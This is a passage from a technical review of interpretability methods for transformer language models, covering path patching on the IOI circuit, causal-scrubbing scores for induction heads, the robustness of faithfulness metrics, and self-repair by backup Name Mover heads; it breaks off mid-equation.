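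Indirect evidence suggests that such a route is weak. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace credit backwards through a single run without patching. They hold attention weights and MLP activations at their values from that run, which makes each query–key score a sum of contributions from earlier components. They then rank the earlier heads by contribution. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head in each class over 100 prompts and, in brackets, how often the class appeared. It omits layer-0 heads, which receive high credit whether or not a name repeats.

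| Input | S-Inhibition | Induction | Duplicate Token | Previous Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers' queries | 1 (100%) | 4 (63%) | 18 (5%) | 10 (56%) |
| Name Movers' keys | 10 (48%) | 14 (27%) | 13 (19%) | 14 (46%) |
| S-Inhibition Heads' keys | – | 5 (93%) | 4 (91%) | 13 (4%) |
| S-Inhibition Heads' values | – | 2 (96%) | 1 (95%) | 10 (21%) |
| Induction Heads' queries | – | 2 (25%) | 1 (100%) | 10 (36%) |
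| Induction Heads' keys | – | 21 (3%) | 8 (10%) | 3 (98%) |

The connections that Wang and colleagues found all rank near the top, and the classes that detect the repetition rank low on the Name Movers' keys. But a Duplicate Token Head also appears every time on the Induction Heads' queries, with a median rank of 1, although Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched heads into those queries. This Duplicate Token Head must be head 3.0, because layer 0 is left out. The two results measure different things, since a head can contribute a large share of a score even if changing that contribution doesn't change the answer. Chen and colleagues warn that a large contribution need not be causally necessary. The low ranks they report on the Name Movers' keys therefore can't replace a patching experiment.

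A receiver can be important to the model even if path patching through it has no effect, because the pABC sentences keep the grammar of the originals. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads' queries may direct attention to the subject of the last clause in both the original and the pABC sentence, in which case patching would change nothing.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) shows how much an untested receiver can matter. The prompts described swapping a rabbit in Box R with a sock in Box S, followed by a question about what Box R contained. Oh and Demberg traced the answer backwards by path patching, alternating between queries and values as receivers. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, they found a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads. It reached an accuracy of 0.89 on its own, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of heads.

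They never used keys as a receiver in this search. Later they directly edited the queries and keys of the group of heads that works out which box's original contents to retrieve. They shifted these vectors by the average difference between two box–object pairs and measured the change in the log ratio of attention to the two pairs. In Gemma 2 9B, editing the queries changed it by 2.66 and editing the keys by 2.08. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the queries changed it by only 0.18, about the same as a random edit (0.17), while editing the keys changed it by 1.20. The keys therefore carry much of the relevant information in the Llama model, and a search limited to queries and values can't identify the heads that write this information into the keys.

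### Several receivers at once

The Name Movers' queries are three receivers, one each for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Wang and colleagues' algorithm computes a new value for each receiver in pass 3 and inserts all three together in pass 4. Because the heads lie in different layers, the routes included in the patch are harder to identify than they seem.

Take head 8.6 as the sender. Its output can reach the queries of 9.6 and 9.9 through or around MLP 8, which gives two routes to each. It can reach the query of 10.0 through or around MLP 8 and through or around MLP 9, which gives four. Now consider three complete routes:

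- 8.6 → MLP 9 → query of 10.0 → logits. The experiment includes this route, because MLP 9 recomputes in pass 3 and affects the saved query of 10.0.
- 8.6 → query of 9.9 → MLP 9 → logits. The experiment includes this one too, because everything after 9.9 recomputes in pass 4.
- 8.6 → MLP 9 → logits. The experiment excludes this route, because 8.6 has its reference value in pass 4 and the route contains no receiver.

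No set of edges can express this choice. The first route requires the edge from head 8.6 to MLP 9, the second requires the edge from MLP 9 to the logits, and any set with both edges also contains the third route. We need a set of paths, or a graph with two copies of MLP 9, one for each role. The algorithm provides the copies by computing MLP 9 twice. In pass 3, MLP 9 responds to the change in 8.6 with head 9.9 frozen, and in pass 4, it responds to the change in 9.9 with 8.6 at its reference value.

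Grouping also cuts routes between receivers. A change in the output of 9.9 would normally alter the query of 10.0. Pass 4 replaces that query with the one from pass 3, when 9.9 was frozen, so the route 8.6 → 9.9 → query of 10.0 disappears. If 9.9 were the only receiver, the model would recompute the query of 10.0 and the route would count. Adding 10.0 to the group therefore opens four routes from 8.6 and closes others. The group's effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects even without nonlinearity, because the separate experiments include routes that the joint one cuts. Pass 4 overwrites only the query, so a change in 9.9 can still enter 10.0 through the key and value at END.

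The group also leaves out heads that may respond to the same sender. *Weights Read and Write Features* traces part of head 11.10's query to the output of 8.6, and 11.10 lowers Mary's logit when it attends to "Mary". If 8.6 turns both the Name Movers and 11.10 towards "Mary", the effect through 11.10 cancels part of the benefit. The experiment has only the Name Movers' queries as receivers, so it omits 8.6's direct influence on 11.10 and may overstate how much 8.6 helps overall.

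### Separating the position of a name from the name itself

The S-Inhibition Heads could turn attention away from the first "John" by sending either a token signal ("avoid John") or a position signal ("avoid the place where the repeated name first occurred"). To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-Inhibition Heads and let the rest of the model recompute. They did not use path patching here because the Name Mover, Negative and Backup Heads respond to earlier heads of these classes, and path patching would have ignored those interactions.

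The replacement outputs came from sentences that changed one signal, both or neither. The table shows each change using the Mary and John sentence and gives the average logit difference, still measured as Mary minus John. The last column gives the paper's approximation, $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$. Each variable is 1 if its signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted, while $S_{\text{tok}}$ can also be 0, for an unrelated name.

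| Sentence that supplies the outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | Original | Unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
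| When Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | Inverted | Unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Inverting the position signal alone gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary", while inverting the token signal alone only reduces the logit difference in favor of "Mary". Wang and colleagues report that the approximation's mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. Most of this error comes from a constant offset, not from interaction between the signals. All six measured values lie above the approximation, by an average of 0.28, and adding that constant would reduce the mean error to about 3%.

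We can also calculate the interaction between the two signals from the four corners of the table. Inverting only the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and inverting only the token signal lowers it by 1.78. Inverting both lowers it by 6.71, which is 0.39 more than the sum of the separate drops, or about 6% of the joint effect. The two signals are nearly additive, even though the later heads interact with one another. This result concerns two kinds of information in the same four outputs, so we can't infer from it that the effects of the four heads, or of the routes leaving them, are also additive.

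The position signal seems to be relative. Lengthening the beginning of the source sentence while keeping S1 and S2 the same distance apart had almost no effect (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after).

The same method helped locate the source of the position signal. Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences with altered position signals produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the names but not their positions produced less than 8% of that drop, so the token signal must have another source. The S-Inhibition Heads may read it from the embedding of "John" at S2, perhaps after the first MLP has processed it. Testing only attention heads as senders could not reveal such a source, whatever the receiver.

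*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment without the unrelated names and obtained $0.048 + 2.005\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\,S_{\text{tok}}$, so the position signal again had more than twice the weight. It also tested whether particular S-Inhibition Heads carry particular signals, by patching every subset of the four and comparing each result with this formula. For the position signal, patching heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together gave the lowest mean squared error, 2.45. For the token signal, the lowest errors came from patching 7.9 alone (2.80) and 8.10 alone (2.82).

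These errors are too large to support a clean separation between the two signals. An error of 2.80 means the predictions are typically off by about 1.7, while inverting the token signal should change the logit difference by only 1.5. Part of the error comes from variation between sentences, since the formula makes the same prediction for all of them. But patching a whole head replaces both signals if the head carries both, so choosing which heads to patch can't separate them.

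### The same search in other models and tasks

Merullo and colleagues followed the same sequence of receivers in GPT-2 medium. Patching into the queries of the name-copying heads identified a small group of inhibition heads, including 12.3 and 13.4, and patching into the values of those heads identified duplicate token and induction heads. The larger model has many name-copying heads, so they tried different subsets as the receiver and found that the choice made no noticeable difference.

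When Merullo and colleagues patched into the queries of the negative head 19.1, the main senders were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. These were mostly different from the senders they found for the ordinary name-copying heads, so a search that used only those heads as receivers would have missed them.

Patching into the same receiver can also reveal different senders on another task. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Many of the heads that had copied names copied colours on this task, but patching into their queries revealed heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which attend mainly to the object in question and the word "color". Patching the inhibition heads into the same queries raised the logit difference by about 1 to 3%, so those heads slightly reduced it on this task.

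They then tested the connection directly by forcing three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. The copying heads attended less to those colours, as expected from the IOI circuit, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 81.5%. Also forcing head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%. The inhibition heads can therefore steer the copying heads on this task. Path patching on the unmodified model had given them a small effect of the wrong sign because it measured only the signal they were sending on those prompts.

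The main senders to a head's keys and to its queries can also lie in separate parts of a model. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) studies a small transformer in which an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the answer. The prompt defines symbols for colours and rules for rearranging them, and the model has to apply a rule to new symbols. One decoder head, the output head, is mainly responsible for selecting the next colour. With its keys as the receiver, the main senders were encoder heads 1.1 and 0.5, which tag each colour with the position of its symbol in the question. With its queries as the receiver, the main sender was decoder head 0.6, which uses information from encoder heads 1.0 and 1.2 to specify the position needed next. The output head attends to the colour for which the two positions match.

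The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Tang and colleagues also changed the test. For the keys, they kept one encoder head at a time and replaced the others with averages, which tests whether a head is sufficient. Several encoder heads each supplied part of the information for the queries, so there they removed one head at a time, which tests whether a head is necessary. A further experiment supports the division between keys and queries. When they froze the queries and swapped two symbols' position information on the route to the keys, the output head's attention moved from one colour to the other, as their account predicts.

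## Induction heads: testing a whole set of paths at once

Wang and colleagues found the connections of the IOI circuit a few at a time, by sending a change along them and measuring the logit difference. This shows which connections matter, but not how much of the behaviour they account for together. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues instead named all the paths they thought mattered, switched every other path to the counterfactual input, and measured how much the output changed.

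### Scoring a claim about paths

A hypothesis $H$ consists of a computational graph, a set $P$ of important paths, a distribution $D$ of pairs of reference and counterfactual inputs, and a measure $\delta$ of the difference between two outputs. Once Treeify has given each path its own copy of the input, the paths in $P$ get the reference input $x_r$ and all others get the counterfactual input $x_c$. Call the resulting output $G_H(x_r, x_c)$. The average unexplained effect is

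$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r,x_c)\sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)\big].$$

To put this number on a scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the unexplained effect of the hypothesis that no path matters:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}(H)}, \qquad \text{ATE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big].$$

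A score of 100% means switching the unimportant paths never changed the output. The score can fall below zero because switching some of the paths can move the output further than switching all of them.

The paper equates $G_H(x_r,x_c)$ with Pearl's path-specific effect for the unimportant paths, but Pearl's definition also subtracts the reference output, so the effect is $G_H(x_r,x_c) - G(x_r)$. When $\delta$ is the absolute difference, the AUE is the average size of this effect, so a hypothesis does well if the paths it leaves out have a joint effect close to zero on most inputs.

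For the induction study, the output is the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. That token always comes from the reference text, and $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the two losses. Paths that only move probability between wrong tokens therefore count as unimportant. A counterfactual text can raise the loss so much that the denominator becomes very large and even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%.

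### The two-head explanation of induction

Induction means continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. After [A][B] … [A], the model predicts [B]. GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", for example, and after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" it becomes much more confident that "athan" comes next. Elhage and colleagues explained this behaviour with two heads. If $j$ is the position of [B] and $i$ that of the second [A], the explanation has three steps:

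1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from $j$ to $j-1$ and adds to the stream at $j$ the information that [A] came just before.
2. An induction head in a later layer has a query at $i$ that represents [A]. It matches the key at $j$, so the head attends to $j$.
3. The head's value carries [B] from $j$ to $i$ and raises its logit there.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. The model adds positional information only to queries and keys, so none enters the residual stream. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. The researchers measured the loss at every token, whether or not it gave an opportunity for induction, in the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 examples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The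 model had not seen these examples in training.

The hypotheses concern only paths through heads 1.5 and 1.6, and the rest of the model runs on the reference text. A score of 0% therefore corresponds to switching the text on every path through these two heads, not throughout the model. This switch changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average.

### From 28% to 73.5%

The first version of the hypothesis restricts each input of the induction heads to what the two-head explanation requires:

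- The value depends only on the token at $j$, which it reads directly from the embedding. This explained 64.1%.
- The query depends only on the token at $i$, also read directly. This explained 48.7%.
- The key depends only on head 0.0, which may itself read any token up to $j$. This explained 53.3% (53.5% in a second table in the paper).

With all three restrictions, the score was 28.2%. One test sentence was a song lyric in which "I missed you so bad" is followed by "I missed you so", and the model correctly repeats "bad". The three restrictions keep 15 paths for this sentence. Thirteen of them lead to the key at the first "bad", one for each token that head 0.0 can attend to. Counted the same way, $8 \times 13 + 1 = 105$ paths lead from the text to that key.

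The second version added paths that carry the same information by other routes. Several heads in layer 0 attend partly to the position they write to, so they add a linear transformation of that position's token there. An induction head can learn to read the token from this as well as from the embedding. To test the query, the researchers computed it on a spliced text, with the last token from the reference and all earlier ones from the counterfactual. The score for the query rose from 48.7% to 72.6%, and the corresponding change to the value raised its score from 64.1% to 86.2%. The two-head explanation was therefore largely right about which token these inputs depend on, but it left out some of the routes by which the token reaches them.

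The new version of the key let all eight heads in layer 0 carry information from the token at $j-1$ but removed everything earlier. This barely raised the score, to 55.8%, which suggested that the earlier tokens were useful. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, particularly 0.6, spread their attention over several recent ones. The model could therefore be matching longer sequences, [A1][A2][B] … [A1][A2], which give stronger evidence for [B] than a single repeated token.

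The third version let queries and keys draw on a window of recent tokens. A window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well, raised the overall score from 48.6% to 55.2%.

By now the hypothesis contained every path that induction should need, but almost half the effect was still unexplained. To find which tokens were responsible, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fixed one reference text, drew many counterfactual texts, and recorded the average change in loss at each token, this time keeping its sign. They patched only the paths through head 1.5 that the hypothesis left out. The reference text, an article about concerts, mentioned "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". The original model predicted "Folk" again after the later "Newport". The patched model was worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" was lower. Its loss was higher on repeated words such as "Newport".

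The second pattern led the researchers to propose that head 1.5 has another function, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur and raises their logits, whatever precedes them. Its attention patterns fit this, since it keeps returning to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC". They also scored the third version on two subsets of tokens. Where induction helps, the AUE was 0.219, or 24% of the baseline for that subset. Where a less common word recurs, it was 0.777, or 54%. (These baselines differ from the 0.702 above, so the shares are not comparable with the other scores.)

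Induction requires the key at "Folk" to show that "Newport" came before it, while parroting requires the key at "Newport" to identify "Newport" itself. The final version therefore let the key of head 1.5 also read the token at its own position, directly or through layer 0. This raised the score by 18.3 points, the largest gain after the change to positional paths.

| Version | Value | Query | Key | All restrictions together |
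|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head explanation | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With positional paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With a three-token window | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| With parroting by head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

### Why the unexplained shares do not add up

The first row of the table appears to test additivity. The restrictions on value, query and key leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained, which sum to 133.9%. Applied together, they leave 71.8%. The 62.1-point difference may seem to come from interaction inside the induction heads, where queries multiply keys and attention weights multiply values.

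The metric can produce such a gap without any interaction. Suppose that on one token the value restriction raises the loss by 0.3 and the query restriction lowers it by 0.2. If the effects add exactly, the two together raise it by 0.1. The AUE ignores signs, however, so it records 0.3 and 0.2 for the separate tests and 0.1 for the joint one. In general, if $v$, $q$ and $k$ are the changes in loss from the three restrictions, additivity guarantees only that

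$$\mathbb{E}\,|v + q + k| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|v| + \mathbb{E}\,|q| + \mathbb{E}\,|k|.$$

The gap could be this large without any interaction. If the three changes added exactly and were independent and normally distributed around zero, the joint share would be $\sqrt{35.9^2 + 51.3^2 + 46.7^2} \approx 78.1\%$, not far from the measured 71.8%. The real changes probably raise the loss more often than they lower it, which would bring the additive prediction closer to the sum of the three shares, 133.9%, so we can't tell from the table how much interaction there is. Only a joint share above that sum would have proved interaction.

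A signed measure avoids this problem, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* reports an earlier test, on what appears to be the same model, that measured the change in mean loss on tokens where induction is especially useful. Switching the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the percentage of that increase that remained under each restriction.

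| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | Sum | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head explanation | 10 | 49 | 21 | 80 | 65 |
| Other layer 0 heads, reading only the current or previous token | 3 | 24 | 14 | 41 | 38 |
| Three-token window for queries and keys | 3 | 13 | 9 | 25 | 24 |
| Four layer 0 heads left intact for queries and keys | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The first row still has a gap of 15 points, and different signs on different tokens can't explain this one. If a poor query already keeps an induction head from finding [B], a poor key does less further damage, which would produce a gap in this direction. The gap is only about 0.008 in loss, so sampling error may account for part of it, although each text had the same counterfactual partner in every experiment to reduce such error.

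In the other rows, the sum and the joint figure are almost equal. Smaller restrictions should interact less, since an interaction depends on the product of two changes. But in the path-patching study, the positional version still left 85.4% unexplained by the sum and 51.4% unexplained jointly. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tokens and slightly different restrictions, but it suggests the absolute value produced much of the gap in the path-patching results.

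There is still a good reason to use the absolute value. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested hypotheses about small artificial programs with known workings. Some false hypotheses recovered the full loss because the substitutions improved the program's answers on some inputs and worsened them on others, and these changes cancelled out. This happened mainly when the program itself made mistakes, as every language model does. For example, removing part of the induction mechanism lowered the loss at the "Jazz" token.

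A reply under the post defends the signed average because a measure that compares outputs on each input will penalise an explanation for leaving out random interference, even if that interference doesn't affect the model's average performance. An experimenter who saves the signed change for each token can calculate both measures, and needs the signed one to test for additivity.

### One counterfactual text for all the switched paths

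When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues switch a set of paths, they give every path the same counterfactual text. One reason is that the result shouldn't depend on how we draw the graph. Suppose a head in layer 0 is unimportant, and we redraw it as two parts with $f = f_a + f_b$. With one counterfactual text $c$, the parts still sum to $f(c)$, so the redrawing makes no difference. With two texts, the induction head would receive $f_a(c_1) + f_b(c_2)$, which may not match the layer-0 head's output on any text, and the layer-0 head could look important only because we split it.

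Using the same text for every path also lets the effects of opposing paths cancel, as in the sign-reversing network. A good score therefore shows that we can switch all the paths together, but not that each one is inactive.

As in the IOI experiments, whatever the two inputs have in common counts as unimportant. The induction hypotheses leave out the paths that carry positional information because that information is the same in both texts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed the same effect on GPT-2 small with the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model usually continues this prompt with another number. Adding noise to N for the paths through head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, but switching those paths to a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps to recognise that a number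 is present, and both prompts in the second experiment contain one.

### Enough paths, or all of them

A high score shows that the named paths are enough to keep the output in place while the others change, but not that the model uses only those paths. The paper gives the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three that keep the reference input decide the result, so each of the ten groups of three has an AUE of zero, though it leaves out two voters that do the same work. By default, the researchers would prefer a group of three to the full set of five because it explains the output with fewer paths.

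Exact voting is unlikely in a transformer, but several heads that feed a saturating function behave much the same way. In the experiment with numbers, for instance, keeping only 2 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and keeping 8 recovered 98.0%. Other heads may carry the same information without adding to the score.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the voting example by treating a component's inputs as the inputs of a logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an "ADDER" sums them. The smallest set of edges that preserves the output contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge into each OR gate. A search that favours small sets will therefore drop the other inputs to each OR gate.

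To check for omissions, researchers usually corrupt the edges in the set and leave the rest of the model intact. If the behaviour survives, something outside the set also supports it. This check has the opposite weakness, because breaking one input disables an AND gate. The smallest set that passes therefore contains every edge into the OR and ADDER gates but only one into each AND gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues address this by combining noising, which finds all the inputs of AND gates, with denoising, which finds all the inputs of OR gates.

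The two checks can disagree. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts, in a model built as a testbed for interpretability. Fourteen of the circuits, run on their own, gave the target word at least 95% of its original probability. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts. So for some prompts the circuit could reproduce the prediction, but the model still gave the word more than a fifth of its original probability without it.

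Many different sets of edges are each sufficient for copying tasks like induction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 automated searches for circuits in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and the searches covered three samples for each level of word frequency. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three searches at the same frequency level, but the resulting circuits performed equally well on each other's test data. Although the circuits differed, removing one reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases.

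Previous-token and induction heads were over-represented among the edges shared by every kind of word. These edges alone recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy, and the largest model had the lowest figure. As in the two-layer model, the standard induction mechanism is present but needs many supporting paths.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also show why it matters to test paths or edges rather than whole heads. When they kept every outgoing edge of the components in the common core, instead of only the edges the search had selected, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. An explanation can therefore pass a test that keeps whole heads even if it is wrong about what those heads connect to.

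### How much the score depends on the test

Later researchers usually call such scores "faithfulness" and define them in many ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rescored the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. Replacing edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Taking replacement values from single prompts gave lower scores than using averages, and the order of averaging and dividing also changed the scores. The paper left out tests of full paths, which are often impractical in models with many more than two layers.

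A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the full model's margin, while a set of 189 did better than the full model. The proportion explained can't exceed 100%, because the AUE counts any departure from the original output, including an improvement, as an error.

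The score can also rank explanations wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. The difference was usually small, with the preferred circuit worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Restoring some of the intact model's signals around the circuits corrected 96 of 100 selected misrankings, so the replacement activations had influenced which circuit scored higher.

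Averages also hide rare failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the IOI circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on the average logit difference but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's wrong answers. In one of their test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts, less than 1%, so those prompts would barely affect even an average of absolute differences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average when rare failures matter.

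## Name Mover Heads and their backups: interaction measured

The IOI circuit also contains components that duplicate one another's function. To check that they hadn't missed any copies of the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known heads at once, replacing their outputs with averages over pABC sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path-patching search for direct effects, this time on the model without its Name Movers. Several heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly were now the main contributors. Negative Name Mover Head 11.10 lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it. From the heads that raised it, they picked the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and named them the Backup Name Mover Heads. They describe this choice as arbitrary.

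The Backup Name Mover Heads in "Interpretability in the Wild" vary in behavior. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly copies "John" from its first occurrence, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

### What freezing hides

The original search could not have shown the compensation, because it froze the other heads at the outputs they have when the Name Movers work normally. Patching each backup head separately doesn't show it either, because the Name Movers are still intact.

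If nothing is frozen, the result includes the compensation but doesn't show how large it is. A small drop could mean that the head contributes little, or that it contributes a lot and later components replace most of it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separate the two by subtraction:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

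Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when later components can respond, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If the head's contribution falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

### Where the replacement comes from

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured direct contributions to the logit difference before and after removing the three Name Movers. They removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero instead of to an average, and the logit difference fell by 11%. The table gives each group's contribution, and the row for everything else is the total minus the heads' contributions.

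| Source | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Logit difference** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

The eight backup heads supply slightly less than half of the replacement. The other 133 heads supply the rest, mostly because they stop opposing the correct name. These 133 include the two Negative Name Mover Heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already found that those two heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

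McDougall and colleagues explain how backup heads and negative heads can both respond to the removal of the Name Movers. When the Name Movers promote "Mary", backup heads attend less to "Mary" and negative heads attend more to it. Without the Name Movers, backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly, while negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less. Both changes raise the logit for "Mary".

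Gong and colleagues also tested how much the backup heads' response matters. They removed the Name Movers and froze the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, while letting the other heads' outputs change. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the earlier 1.11 rise in the eight heads' direct contribution. Later heads could still respond to the freezing, which may explain why the loss wasn't larger.

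### Self-repair on ordinary text

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after ablating whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda tested whether it also happens when only one head is ablated and the text was not designed for a specific task. In Pythia-1B, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an unrelated text and measured the effect over a million tokens. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, but the compensation was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after they ablated a head that had been increasing it.

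Some of this repair needs no later head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final layer norm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

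They estimate that layer norm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect across models, though they regard the figure as rough. The share is probably lower for IOI, because rescaling changes a logit difference less than it changes a single logit. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale of every layer norm, 81% of the growth in the eight backup heads' ablation effects remained, so rescaling explains little of these heads' response.

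Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that act like the negative heads. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and its output causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most strongly compensating neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of one late head in over 40% of cases. The compensating neurons varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

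### A standby or a standing response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that backup heads respond to the Name Movers all the time and that ablation only makes the response visible, although the word "backup" suggests a head that stays inactive until something fails.

To test this on IOI, they used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. They moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one sentence to their values on the other. The position on this line is $\lambda$, which is 1 for the original output, 0 halfway and −1 for the output from the other sentence. At each step they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later head $r$, meaning how much the logit difference falls when that head gets the output it would have on the partner sentence. A head that switches on only after serious damage would give a flat line followed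 by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues predicted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head contributes more as the Name Movers' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tested the circuit's nine heads in layers 10 and 11, where heads can respond to the change, and also head 11.6. Seven of the ten heads fit the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, followed by head 11.2 at −0.127. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the backups that resemble Name Movers, showed no measurable response.

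The remaining head, 11.10, gave a curve because it responds to the Name Movers largely through 10.7, another compensating head. When Ahmad and colleagues moved 10.7 along with the Name Movers, the curve became a line and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27.

It is more certain that there is no threshold than that the relationship is linear. Ahmad and colleagues tested the line on steps between the ones they had fitted, so another smooth curve could also have passed the test. Gong and colleagues found the same gradual pattern when they shrank the Name Movers' outputs to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The average loss from removing a backup head rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 respectively.

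Neither experiment explains why training produces backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause, because it randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that successive layers refine a shared guess, and that a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. As evidence, they report that backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read.

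### Four runs instead of two

All these results concern one head's effect depending on what the others do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure that dependence by comparing noising with denoising. Let $h$ be a head's output on the IOI sentence and $h'$ its output on the pABC sentence. Let $r$ and $r'$ be what its bypass contributes to the residual stream on the two sentences, and let $\Phi(r, h)$ be the resulting logit difference. The two patching directions give

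$$
\begin{aligned}
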